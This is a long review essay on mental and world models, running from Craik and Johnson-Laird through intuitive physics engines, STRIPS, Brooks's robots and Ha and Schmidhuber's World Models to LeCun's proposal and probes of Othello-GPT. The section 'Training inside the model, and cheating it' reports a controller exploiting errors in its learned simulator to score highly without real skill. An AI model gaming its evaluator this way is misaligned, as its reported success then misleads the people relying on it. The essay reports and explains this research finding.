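Johnson-Laird accepts that probabilities influence reasoning, and that people may be trying to gain as much information as possible in Peter Wason's puzzle, where they choose which evidence to check against a rule. But he argues that a theory without deduction can't explain how untrained people solve Sudoku puzzles or how anyone invented logic and mathematics. The card illusion is also difficult for a purely probabilistic theory to explain, because the premises make the probability of an ace exactly zero.

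A probabilistic theory can be compatible with mental models, because it may specify which answer a person should give without specifying how the person works it out. Running a model many times is one way to estimate a probability, and the later theories of simulation combine probability and models in this way.

### Beliefs about how things work

A second book called *Mental Models*, edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens, also appeared in 1983. Anderson, Howe and Tolmie explain that its chapters deal with particular physical subjects such as heat, electricity and falling objects, whereas Johnson-Laird's treatment is general. In Gentner and Stevens's sense, a mental model is what someone believes about how a device or physical process works. Such a model can last for years, while a model of cups and jugs can disappear once the problem is solved.

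In their chapter on electricity, Gentner and Gentner compared two common ways to think about a circuit. Some people imagine the current as water in pipes, and others as a crowd passing through gates. The water comparison makes it easier to see why two batteries in a row push harder than one, since they act like one water tank on top of another. Two resistors side by side are easier to understand with the crowd comparison, because they let more current through than one resistor, just as two gates let more people through than one.

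A person can run such a model to predict what will happen, even if the model is partly wrong. Simulation is therefore central to this sense of "mental model", while preserving the structure of the real system is an ideal that people's beliefs often fall short of. People can also change the model by switching from one comparison to another.

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, disagree with the conclusion that human intuition doesn't fit Newton's laws at all. Some psychologists had drawn it from research on falling objects, which made people's physical beliefs look badly wrong. Battaglia and colleagues point out that most people in the early experiments typically answered correctly, and that in later experiments intuitions were often very accurate when people watched or handled moving objects.

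### A physics engine in the head

Battaglia and colleagues take up Craik's comparison of thought to an engineer testing a bridge design before it is built. They propose that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that makes objects fall and collide in video games. To test this, they use an existing physics program to predict how people will judge towers of blocks.

The program first makes a guess about the scene. Since people can't see exactly where each block is, it moves every block by a small random amount from its true position. It may also add a small unseen force, such as a breeze or a slight knock. It then applies simple physical rules over one short interval after another until it reaches a final scene. It repeats all this with a fresh guess each time, and averages the results. If *s* is the state of the scene, *f* the physical rules and *q* the share of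 blocks that end up fallen, the verdict after *N* runs is

$$J=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q\left(s^{(i)}_{\text{end}}\right),\qquad s^{(i)}_{t+1}=f\left(s^{(i)}_t\right)$$

A stack of two blocks shows the effect of the random guesses. Each block is 10 centimetres wide, and the centre of the upper one is 4 centimetres to the right of the centre of the lower one. The upper block would fall if its centre were more than 5 centimetres out, beyond the edge of the lower block, so it stays put. But if the guesses about its position vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, they put the centre beyond the edge in about 31 percent of runs. If the upper block is only 1 centimetre off-centre, they do so in about 2 percent. The engine therefore treats the first stack as risky and the second as safe, although neither would fall.

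The risk of collapse grows with a tower's height. If nine joints each had an independent 31 percent chance of giving way, the tower would collapse in 96 percent of runs. One tower in the experiments stayed up, but only just, although the model predicted it would almost certainly fall and people judged it to be among the least stable of all.

In the first experiment, 13 people rated on a seven-point scale whether each of 60 ten-block towers would fall. In later experiments, people judged which direction a tower would fall, or saw towers in which some blocks were ten times as heavy as others. In the last one, people saw red and yellow blocks on a table, which sometimes had raised edges, and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped it. An arrow sometimes showed the direction of the bump.

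Battaglia and colleagues correlated people's average judgements with the engine's (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no match). They also tested versions of the engine that ignored something relevant.

| Judgement | Full engine | Reduced engine | What the reduced engine ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 | Uncertainty |
| In which direction? | 0.80 | 0.61 | Uncertainty |
| Will it fall, with unequal weights? | 0.80 | 0.63 | Differences in weight |
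| In which direction, with unequal weights? | 0.78 | 0.41 | Differences in weight |
| Which colour, with no arrow? | 0.89 | 0.68 | Raised edges |
| Which colour, with an arrow? | 0.86 | 0.64 | Raised edges |

The engine that ignored uncertainty predicted the physical outcomes more accurately, since it started from the true positions, but it was worse at predicting people's judgments. In the first experiment, those judgments matched the true outcome only 66 percent of the time. People didn't improve with practice, and a new group that never saw the outcomes gave almost the same average ratings. The participants therefore seem to have relied on physical knowledge they already had.

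A model with enough adjustable settings can fit almost any data, so this model's success on five tasks with few changes is better evidence for it than a high correlation on one would be. The researchers chose the amount of uncertainty to fit the first experiment and kept it for the next three. They adjusted the weight ratio in the third experiment and the strength of the bump in the fifth.

People probably run the engine only a few times for each judgement. Battaglia and colleagues compared the variability of people's answers with that of the engine's answers, and estimated that each judgement used three to seven runs. With five runs, a person's estimate of the 31 percent risk in the two-block stack would typically be wrong by about 21 percentage points. The average of 13 people's estimates would typically be wrong by only 6, so a group's average can look as if it came from someone who ran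 the engine many times, even if each member ran it only a few times.

### Rules and partial simulations

Good predictions of people's answers don't prove that people simulate. *Object geometry serves humans’ intuitive physics of stability* describes an older theory, that people learn rules from experience. Someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall off a table expects a half-supported plate to fall too, because the two scenes look alike. This inference doesn't require the person to simulate the plate's fall.

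Battaglia and colleagues tested an account of this kind by trying to predict people's judgements from visible features such as the number, position and height of the blocks. The features predicted the judgements less well than the engine did in every experiment, including an extra one with towers of equal height, and the researchers had to choose a new combination of features for each task. This is evidence against simple rules about those features, but people may have learned subtler ones. The uncertainty in people's answers doesn't show whether they simulate or use rules, because rules can give uncertain answers too. *When it all falls down*, a study of how intuitive physics relates to spatial ability, leaves open whether "mental simulation, rule-based reasoning, or some combination thereof" produces physical predictions.

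*Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* reports that, in brain scans, regions involved in physical judgements respond more strongly to unstable scenes than to stable ones. The researchers predicted this, reasoning that an unstable scene gives the brain more to simulate, but such a scene may also attract more attention. A stronger overall response also doesn't show whether the brain represented a block halfway through its fall. The recordings from rats at a junction are more direct evidence, because Johnson and Redish could decode which places the activity represented and in what order.

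Even people who do simulate may not simulate everything. Battaglia and colleagues expect people to use the least demanding approximation that works, and found signs that they use rules instead when a simulation would take too much time and precision. A person who wants to know whether one block on a table will fall might simulate only that block and its neighbours.

If people simulate only parts of a scene, they should sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. An intuitive physics engine that always simulated the whole scene would never make this mistake. If it ran seven times and a red block fell in three of the runs, the red block and a yellow block could both fall in at most three. Someone who simulates different parts of the scene for the two questions could still judge "both fall" to be more likely than "red falls". People do make this kind of mistake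 outside physics. Johnson-Laird describes a study in which more than 500 Italian high-school graduates judged how probable various explanations were, for example of why a gun hadn't fired. They considered it more probable that someone had emptied the gun and there were no bullets in the chamber than that either of these things was true by itself.

The first step of the engine may also need revision. In that step, the engine guesses the blocks' positions, with errors scattered randomly around the true ones. Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026), in *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, report that people's visual memory of towers is biased toward physical stability. If people's memories of towers are systematically distorted, random error alone won't describe the positions they start from, at least when the tower is no longer in view.

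The intuitive physics engine satisfies two of Craik's demands more fully than Johnson-Laird's layouts do. It represents shapes, positions, weights and forces, its rules change them roughly as real physics would, and it must run forward to give an answer. How far it satisfies the third demand is less clear. When an arrow showed where the bump would come from, participants had to imagine a particular bump that never took place. When the arrow's direction changed, the changes in their answers correlated at 0.64 with the changes in the engine's. But a version of the engine that left out the arrow's direction still correlated with their judgements at 0.82, not reliably worse than the full engine's 0.86. The experimenters also chose the bump, and participants did not have to decide what to do. Battaglia and colleagues wrote that they were extending the engine to planning, which would bring it closer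 to an organism that compares its own possible actions.

### Models built for the occasion

A physics engine for blocks can't predict who will win a canoe race, because its designers chose in advance which variables it represents. People can take almost anything into account, such as a rower's sore shoulder or a bad night's sleep. A model of everything a person knows would solve this problem but would take far too long to run. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Wong, Collins and colleagues propose that people instead build a small model for each question, with only the variables that seem relevant.

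They built a system that works this way. Given a short story about a tournament, a language model first translates the results and the questions into code. It then writes background knowledge that might matter, such as the fact that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which things depend on which. It produces eight versions of this background, scores them and keeps the best. It turns the chosen version into a probabilistic program, which makes random choices so that each run produces one imaginary tournament. The computer runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the known results, and calculates the answers from the rest.

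A much simpler program can show why this produces consistent answers. Suppose Ada and Ben row four races against each other. One of them is stronger, and before the races each is equally likely to be the stronger one. The stronger rower wins unless he or she makes little effort, which happens in one race in five. Ada wins the first three races and Ben wins the fourth.

If Ada is stronger, the probability of these results is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024. If Ben is stronger, it is 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064. The first is 16 times the second, so the probability that Ada is stronger is 16/17, or about 94 percent. It was 98 percent before the fourth race, so the defeat lowered it only slightly. The program also gives a 95 percent probability that Ada made little effort in the fourth race, and a 76 percent probability that she will win the next one. These answers are consistent because they come from the same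 imaginary tournaments. If we then learn that Ada hurt her shoulder before the fourth race, the program needs a new variable, and Wong and colleagues' system can write a program that includes one.

Wong and colleagues tested the system with stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and a biathlon. In the first experiment, 78 people read detailed explanations of how strength and effort affect the results. In the second, 80 people read the same stories with most of these explanations removed. For the third, the researchers asked a separate group to invent commentary that would change a prediction, such as that a competitor had just had an energy drink. Twenty people then judged nine stories with such comments. In every experiment, participants answered questions about athletes' abilities, their performance in a particular match and the likely winner of a new match.

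The system's answers were about as close to people's answers as one half of the participants' answers were to the other half's. In most cases, they were closer than the same language model's answers without a program, whether it answered immediately or reasoned in writing first. The advantage was largest in the third experiment, where the comments introduced new variables, and disappeared for the biathlon. Without a program, the language model sometimes gave surprising results too much weight. After a single defeat, it might rate a generally successful athlete as the weaker one, which the program for Ada and Ben would not do.

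These results support the idea that people's judgements about such stories are consistent with one another in the same way as judgements from a small causal model. They are weaker evidence that people build such models, since a different process could produce equally consistent answers. Wong and colleagues compared their system with only one language model, Llama 3.1, from 2024. They expect newer models to answer the questions better without a program, but also to write better programs, and don't know which improvement would matter more.

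The programs preserve structure as causes and effects, such as the influence of effort on speed. Each run simulates a tournament. The system changes its models more freely than Craik described, since it can choose new variables for each question, but it doesn't compare actions it might take itself. It also doesn't revise a program after a failed prediction, which Rochester in 1955 had wanted his "little engines" to do.

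The system is also limited in the variables it can choose. The researchers gave the language model several complete programs as examples, including programs for the other sports, and it was much better at recombining their parts than at inventing new ones. It had trouble with comments about an athlete who was fast until he twisted his ankle in the fourth match, because none of the examples represented the order of events. After the researchers added an example that represented order, the system could handle injuries that affected only the later matches.

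## World models that AI researchers built on purpose, 1950s to 2026

Wong and colleagues' system writes a new model for each question, but AI researchers have been building models into machines since the field began. In 1955, Marvin Minsky hoped for a machine that would explore solutions inside a model of its environment. In 1965, he published a definition of such a model in a paper he had been revising since about 1954.

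### A model for an observer

In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), Minsky calls one object a model of another, for a given observer, to the extent that the observer can use the first to answer questions they care about regarding the second. If the second object is the world, the observer can also get answers from it directly, by experiment. The model is good if the answers it yields to the questions that matter to the observer mostly match those from the world.

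Minsky insisted on including the observer, because definitions that leave the observer out become circular or rely on an unexplained idea of "essential features". The observer's questions also determine what the model is about, which Craik had left open. When the model is inside a person's head, Minsky treats the investigators as the observers, who see that the person can answer questions about the world and attribute this to an internal mechanism. What the model is about then depends on who is studying the person, which Craik would hardly have accepted.

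Under the definition, a model must give correct answers but need not share the structure of what it models. The list of twelve journeys on the ring line is therefore a perfect model for a driver who only asks about those twelve trips. Craik would also have asked whether the list works in the same way as the railway.

Simulation remains central for Minsky, who thinks a creature shows knowledge of the world when it can answer a question about a hypothetical experiment without performing it. He cites Craik as having imagined machinery that could do this for simple physical matters. He thinks broader questions require models of models. I can say how tall I am by consulting my model of myself, but to say what kind of thing I am, I have to describe that model. Minsky sees no paradox in a program that contains a full description of itself and uses it to calculate what it would do in an imagined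 situation. This goes further than Craik, whose organism needed to model nothing about itself except its possible actions.

Minsky also warned against expecting an intelligent machine to keep its model in a separate region, because the machine needs some of its knowledge just to interpret a question.

### A planner with a hand-written model

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a planning program for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The program's "world model" is a list of statements in formal logic, such as the statement that a certain box is in a certain room. Each action the robot can perform has a matching operator, which turns one list into another. The program searches for a series of operators that turns the current list into one that logically implies the goal.

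Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, work through an example. The robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and a door joins the two rooms. The goal is to have a box in room 1. One of the operators is for pushing an object through a door:

| Part of the operator | Content |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The robot and the object are both in the first room, and the door joins it to the second |
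| Statements to delete | The robot's old location and the object's old location |
| Statements to add | The robot is in the second room, and so is the object |

STRIPS first tries to prove from its list that a box is in room 1, and fails. It then looks for an operator whose additions would let the proof continue, and finds the push. The push requires the robot to be in the same room as the box, so STRIPS makes this a new goal and finds that the operator for going through a door achieves it. It then applies the two operators to its list in order:

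| Stage of the plan | Robot | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Room 1 | Room 2 |
| After going through the door | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| After pushing the box back | Room 1 | Room 1 |

The goal follows from the final list, so the robot can carry out the plan. STRIPS therefore fully meets two of Craik's demands. It runs its model ahead of events, and it tries out the alternatives itself and picks one that succeeds. The programmers can also close a door by removing a single statement, much as the peg closed a link on the dial.

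The programmers must make sure that the model preserves structure. The condition φ(T(w, a)) = T′(φ(w), a) holds only if the operator's two lists cover everything that the real action changes, because STRIPS assumes that all other statements remain true. This assumption saves the programmers from specifying everything that each action leaves unchanged, a difficulty known as the frame problem. But if a vase falls off the box on the way through the door and the lists don't cover this, the model still has the vase on the box. Facts derived from other facts can also become false. For example, if the model includes the derived fact that two boxes are next to each other, it becomes false when the robot pushes one of them away, so Fikes and Nilsson had STRIPS record which basic facts each derived fact depends on.

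The researchers expected some plans to go wrong, so they wrote a second program, PLANEX, to check whether the actions so far had produced the intended results. In an imaginary example, the robot plans to push a box under a window so that it can climb up and close the window. It finds another box already there, and PLANEX determines that the robot can use that one instead.

Hand-written models worked in small, simple worlds. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, could answer questions about blocks and pyramids on a table. Such models couldn't handle the complexity of more realistic settings, according to Quanta Magazine.

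### Robots without a model

By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on world models, arguing that "the world is its own best model". A robot that relies on an internal model has to notice every change around it and correct the model before it acts. Looking again avoids the risk of acting on an outdated model. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) proposed replacing modules that pass representations to one another with parallel "activity producers" that each connect perception directly to action.

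His evidence was a series of robots, which he reports ran without supervision in ordinary offices. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, describes one called Allen, which had three layers of control. The first made it avoid objects, the second made it wander and the third made it explore distant places. A History of AI, an unsigned website, describes two others. Genghis weighed less than a kilogram and walked on six legs, each with its own chip, without a central plan. Herbert moved through office corridors and collected empty cans.

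These robots are good evidence that a machine can move around a cluttered building without anything like the STRIPS list. But their sensors could detect most of what they had to respond to, such as an obstacle ahead or a can within reach. Fetching a box from the next room is harder, because a robot with no representation of the box can come across it while wandering but can't set out to get it.

Dangers that a robot has never met are the more serious problem. Craik thought a model could spare an animal "repeated bitter experience", and *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) gives a modern version of the argument, though not in reply to Brooks. A self-driving system without a model may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast is dangerous. A person learning to drive can predict from a general grasp of physics that the car will skid. A designer could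 give a robot a reflex to slow down before bends, but then the designer has to foresee the danger.

Brooks's position was also less extreme than his slogan. A later history of his work, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his complaint that critics had misread him. He rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but allowed "partial models of the world". The remaining disagreement is about how much a robot's model should cover and what the robot should use it for.

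### Learning the model instead

A neural network can learn from recorded experience what tends to follow each action, so nobody has to write the operators by hand. Researchers tried this with simple networks in the 1980s. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber used recurrent networks, which feed their activations back in at the next step and so retain some information about earlier steps. One network predicted what would follow an action, and a second network, called the controller, chose the actions.

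The title of one of his 1990 papers, *Making the World Differentiable*, suggests why he wanted the first network. We can't calculate how the real world would have responded to a slightly different turn of the steering wheel. If a network stands in for the world, we can calculate this for every action and adjust the controller's weights in the direction that improves the predicted result.

David Ha and Schmidhuber returned to this design in 2018 with *World Models* (not the 2026 survey of the same title). They also published a conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work as an explicit homage to the 1990 design, with only the toolkit new.

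The system plays video games and has three parts. An encoder compresses each picture, which consists of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. For a car-racing game, it reduces these to a code *z* of 32 numbers, and it learns to do so by trying to reconstruct the picture from the code. A recurrent network then predicts the next code. Since games involve chance, it gives probabilities for many possible codes rather than a single answer:

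$$P(z_{t+1}\mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$$

Here *a* is the action and *h* is the network's memory of earlier steps. The third part, the controller, takes a weighted sum of *z* and *h* to set the steering, acceleration and brake. Since *z* has 32 numbers and *h* has 256, the controller has 288 × 3 weights and three constants, or 867 adjustable numbers. The other two parts together have almost 4.8 million.

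Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs with random actions as training data. The encoder and predictor learned from these runs without any information about the score. An evolutionary method then improved the controller by testing 64 variants at a time on 16 runs each and using the results to produce the next 64.

The racing game counts as solved if the average score over 100 tracks is at least 900. A controller that received only the current code scored 632 and wobbled on the bends. Adding extra units to the controller raised the score to 788, while adding the predictor's memory instead raised it to 906. The best earlier result on the public leaderboard was 838.

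The controller succeeded by reacting to *h*, which contains information about what is likely to come next. It never tried out alternatives by running the predictor forward to compare a left turn with a right turn. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to a baseball batter who swings at a fast ball without consciously imagining where it will go. It is closer to the use of prediction in Craik's posthumous writings, which is to make up for slow signals, than to the organism that compares its possible actions.

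### Training inside the model, and cheating it

In the second game, based on *Doom*, monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs, and the player moves left or right to dodge them. A run lasts at most 2,100 time steps, about a minute, and the game counts as solved if the player survives more than 750 steps on average. This time, the predictor also learned to predict whether the player would die at the next step, so the controller could practise entirely inside the predictor's output. The controller didn't play the real game until the researchers tested it there.

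In early attempts, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the imagined monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed, but these tricks did nothing in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why such tricks were easy to find. First, the predictor was unreliable in situations unlike its training data, and training a controller to get high scores tends to lead it into those situations. Second, the controller had access to the predictor's memory, rather like a player who can see the inner workings of the game engine.

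The remedy was to make the imagined game more random. A setting called temperature controls how closely the game follows the predictor's probabilities. Suppose the predictor gives a monster a 10 percent chance of firing. At a temperature of 1, the imagined monster fires 10 percent of the time. At 0.1, it practically never fires, because the odds against it rise from nine to one to 9¹⁰ to one, or about 3.5 billion to one. At 1.15, its chance of firing rises to about 13 percent.

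| Temperature during training | Average survival in the imagined game | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller was almost perfect in the imagined game but did slightly worse in the real one than random play, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, it beat the leaderboard's best score of 820. The researchers needed results from the real game to find the best temperature, but three of the five settings passed the threshold, which suggests that success did not depend on one lucky choice. Individual runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556 steps at the best setting.

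A harbour master can still use a tide predictor that ignores storms. Such a fault matters more when a search procedure uses the model to pick the action with the best predicted outcome, because the procedure is more likely to choose actions that the model overrates.

The system clearly meets the requirement for simulation. It meets the requirement for manipulation less clearly, because the alternatives were whole controllers, which the evolutionary method compared during training. Once trained, the controller just reacts. In this respect, the model is more like the tank in which designers tested the *Queen Mary* than like an animal that pauses to consider what to do.

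Training did not guarantee that the model would preserve the game's structure. The predictor got the number of monsters wrong. The encoder reproduced the unimportant brick pattern on *Doom*'s walls but failed to reproduce important tiles on the racing track. The good scores in the real game show that the model preserved enough structure for this controller to dodge fireballs, but not which parts it preserved.

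For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber propose alternating between practice in the model and play in the real game, and rewarding the controller when the predictor is wrong. This reward would lead the controller to parts of the game that the model doesn't yet cover. The prediction error determines how the weights change, whereas Rochester had relied partly on random changes to repair his "little engines".

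### Whom the 2018 paper credits

*World Models* did much to popularise the term, yet surprisingly Ha and Schmidhuber cite neither Craik nor Johnson-Laird in it. They take the general idea from Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics, a method of simulating organisations and societies by computer. They quote a 1971 passage in which he calls the image of the world that we carry in our heads "just a model", made of selected concepts and the relationships between them. Their reference for the quotation links to Wikipedia's article on mental models.

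Forrester's selected concepts and relationships sound much like Craik's small-scale model, but in the quoted passage he doesn't mention running the model or choosing between actions. Those features of the 2018 system come from engineering. Ha and Schmidhuber's cited sources for them are Schmidhuber's papers from 1990 to 2015 and other work on learned models and control. Their paper is therefore poor evidence of direct influence from Craik, though it doesn't rule out indirect influence.

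### What LeCun asks of a world model

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, does cite Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* as the source in psychology for the idea that people, animals and intelligent systems use world models. For the technique, he refers to control engineering, where models that predict the next state from the present state and a possible action have been standard since the 1950s. He cites a 1969 textbook by Bryson and Ho. He does not claim to have been the first to propose these ideas. VentureBeat later added a note to its report on the proposal, acknowledging that it touches on Schmidhuber's earlier research.

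In LeCun's design, the world model fills in what the senses miss about the present and predicts plausible future states, including those that would follow from a proposed series of actions. A separate "cost" module rates how uncomfortable each predicted state would be for the agent, and an "actor" looks for the actions with the lowest total cost. The cost provides a standard for comparing predicted states, which Craik's chapter lacked.

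Suppose a robot is 2 metres along a corridor and needs to reach 10 metres. The actor proposes moves of 3 metres and 1 metre. The model predicts that these would take the robot to 6 metres. If the cost is the square of the remaining distance, it is 4² = 16. Because the modules are differentiable, the actor can calculate that lengthening either move would reduce the cost. It adds 2 metres to each, the model now predicts 10 metres, and the cost falls to zero. The robot makes the first move, of 5 metres. Under model-predictive control, the engineering method LeCun compares this process to, the robot would then look again and make a new plan.

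LeCun wants the model to predict an abstract description of the scene that keeps what the task requires, rather than every detail. He lists leaves in the wind among the things that behave somewhat unpredictably, and a driver doesn't need to know where each leaf will go. The model should predict at several levels of detail and over several time spans, and it has to allow for more than one possible future. He supposes that animals have a single world-model engine that they reconfigure for each task, so what they learn in one task can help in another.

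Abstraction can make structure preservation trivial. If φ assigns the same code to every state of the world, the equation φ(T(w)) = T′(φ(w)) always holds. The model predicts its own code perfectly, but the code contains no information. LeCun therefore requires the codes to be informative as well as predictable. This rules out the trivial solution, but it doesn't ensure that the codes keep the information a particular task needs. He says the two essential questions in building the system are how to train the model and how to represent uncertainty.

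Of these designs, LeCun's is the closest to Craik's organism, because the agent itself compares actions in its model when it chooses what to do. It also has the weakness that Ha and Schmidhuber found, since an actor that searches for the lowest predicted cost may exploit an error in the model instead of finding a good plan.

The proposal has since become the programme of a company, AMI Labs. In lecture slides from April, LeCun (2026) describes systems there that use a world model to predict the consequences of actions and search for actions that accomplish a task. According to Polytechnique Insights, he often gives the intelligence of a cat as his goal, meaning the ability to deal with a new situation, predict what comes next and fill in missing information.

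### Video generators and simulators in 2026

Many products that companies call world models in 2026 do not choose actions. World Labs divides the field by output into planners that produce actions, simulators that produce the state of a scene, and renderers that produce pictures.

World Labs' product Marble is partly a simulator. It generates a 3D scene from text, an image or a video, and includes solid surfaces so that a physics engine can calculate which objects would collide. Battaglia and colleagues' intuitive physics engine also needed explicit shapes and positions. The purpose of a simulator is to preserve structure, but World Labs admits that generated surfaces can look right while they pass through each other or have the wrong scale. The company, which has a commercial interest in simulators, also argues that they are the most important of the three kinds.

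Renderers include Google's Genie 3, which generates video in real time in response to a user's actions. It can simulate what follows from an imagined starting point, but the user chooses which actions to try. World Labs says that renderers have no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. A generated city may look flawless in a drone shot but become incoherent when the viewer tries to drive through it. Such failures show that the structure is unreliable, but they do not prove that the network has none, since training may have produced some that nobody designed.

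## Looking for world states inside trained networks, 2021 to 2026

Ha and Schmidhuber built and trained their world model as a separate part of the system, so they knew where it was. A language model has no such part. Engineers train the whole network to predict the next word, and any world model inside it would have developed without anyone designing it. From about 2021, researchers searched for such models in the activations of trained networks, using probes to read them and interventions to test whether the networks relied on them.

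Alternatively, the networks might only have memorised what *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) calls "surface statistics", a long list of correlations unconnected to the process that produces the text. A network might write "empty" after "pour" because the two words often occur together, without tracking any container.

### Beakers and locked doors

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, took language models already trained on large amounts of text and trained them further on two kinds of simple story. The Alchemy stories describe beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions to pour, mix or empty them. The TextWorld stories come from text adventure games, in which the player opens doors and picks up objects. Keeping track of the beakers would help a network continue the Alchemy stories, because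 these never include an impossible instruction, such as one to empty an empty beaker.

In the recorded lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) explains how the probe worked. It took a statement such as "the second beaker is empty", which a language model had turned into numbers, and the network's activations at one word of the story. A single matrix of weights combined them into a score for whether the statement was true. In Alchemy, the probe recovered the complete final state of about 75 percent of the beakers, but assuming that no beaker ever changes gives 63 percent. In TextWorld, it recovered at least 95 percent of the objects' states. It got every object right in only 14.3 percent of Alchemy scenes and 53.8 percent of TextWorld scenes.

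The state of a beaker was easiest to read from the activations at the words that mention that beaker, so the researchers could combine beaker states from different stories. In one example, the first beaker ends up empty in one story and the second beaker ends up empty in another. The researchers combined the first story's activations for the first beaker with the second story's activations for the second. No story had produced this combination of activations, yet the network's continuations were consistent with two empty beakers much more often than with either original story.

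Critics later found a simpler explanation for part of the Alchemy result. A network that tracks only whether a beaker has been emptied, not how much liquid it holds, can reach most of the probe's accuracy. The critics built a harder version of the task. Language models could still do it, though Andreas reports that this seemed to depend on whether the models had been trained on code as well as ordinary text.

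### A network that continues Othello games

In a board game, researchers know the state of the world exactly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but far too many possible games to memorise. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

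The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black plays E3, the white disc on E4 is trapped between E3 and E5 and turns black, which leaves White with only the disc on D5. White can reply at D3, F3 or F5, each of which traps one black disc between the new white disc and the one on D5.

The network, called Othello-GPT, receives only a list of moves. An arbitrary symbol represents each of the 60 squares where players can move, and nothing in the input indicates that E3 is next to E4 or that there is a board. The researchers generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. For a second network, trained on about 112,000 championship games, the rate was 5 percent.

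To check whether the network had memorised its games, the researchers trained it again without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, not much better than the 27 percent for an untrained network. A slightly more powerful probe, with one layer of hidden units, got only 1.7 percent wrong at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe got at least 25 percent wrong on an untrained network.

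In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell recalls that this result didn't impress her, because the activations might contain only a compressed list of the moves, and a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to compute the board from that list. The comparison with an untrained network does not fully answer her objection, because training might have produced a better-organized list of moves rather than a representation of the board.

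### Flipping a disc

Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore tested whether the network used the board that their probe reported. They kept the trained probe's weights fixed and adjusted the network's activations *x*, in small steps, until the probe reported a board *B′* that they had chosen:

$$x' = x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here *p(x)* is the probe's output, *L* measures how far it is from *B′*, and α is the step size. The network then continued its calculation from the altered activations. The intervention worked best when the researchers repeated it over five layers. If they changed only one layer, the original disc could reappear, because later layers also received information from unaltered activations.

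In the game that opens with E3, an experimenter might change the disc on E4 from black to white. If the network uses the board to choose its moves, its predictions for White should then change.

| Board | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
| Actual board, E4 black | D3, F3, F5 |
| Edited board, E4 white | C4, D3, E2, E6, F5 |

F3 is no longer legal, because E4 no longer holds a black disc to trap. C4, E2 and E6 become legal because each traps a black disc against the new white one. No real game could produce the edited board, since Black's first move always leaves White with a single disc. If the predictions still change correctly, the network can't be recalling what usually follows this position.

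The researchers tested 1,000 positions that can occur in real games and 1,000 that can't. They compared the edited board's legal moves with the same number of the network's most probable moves, counting each illegal move chosen and each legal move missed as an error. The average was 0.12 errors for the possible positions and 0.06 for the impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 for the network's predictions without the intervention. Each wrong choice produces two errors, an illegal move and a missed legal one, so an average of 0.12 means one wrong choice in about 17 positions.

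The researchers used the same method to find which squares affect a particular prediction. They changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the predicted move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned something about strategy.

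These experiments give "manipulable" a different meaning from Craik's. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a world model, in the Othello paper's sense, as simple, interpretable and controllable. The experimenter does the controlling by choosing a disc, changing it and comparing the network's predictions before and after. Craik's organism does all of this itself to decide what to do. The Othello study does not show the network changing a disc to see what would follow, and training gave it no obvious reason to, since the moves were random and it was not trained to win.

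### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether each disc belongs to the current player or to the opponent. The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to distinguish black from white. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes for "mine", "yours" or "empty" classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly, while linear probes for "black", "white" or "empty" reached only 75 percent.

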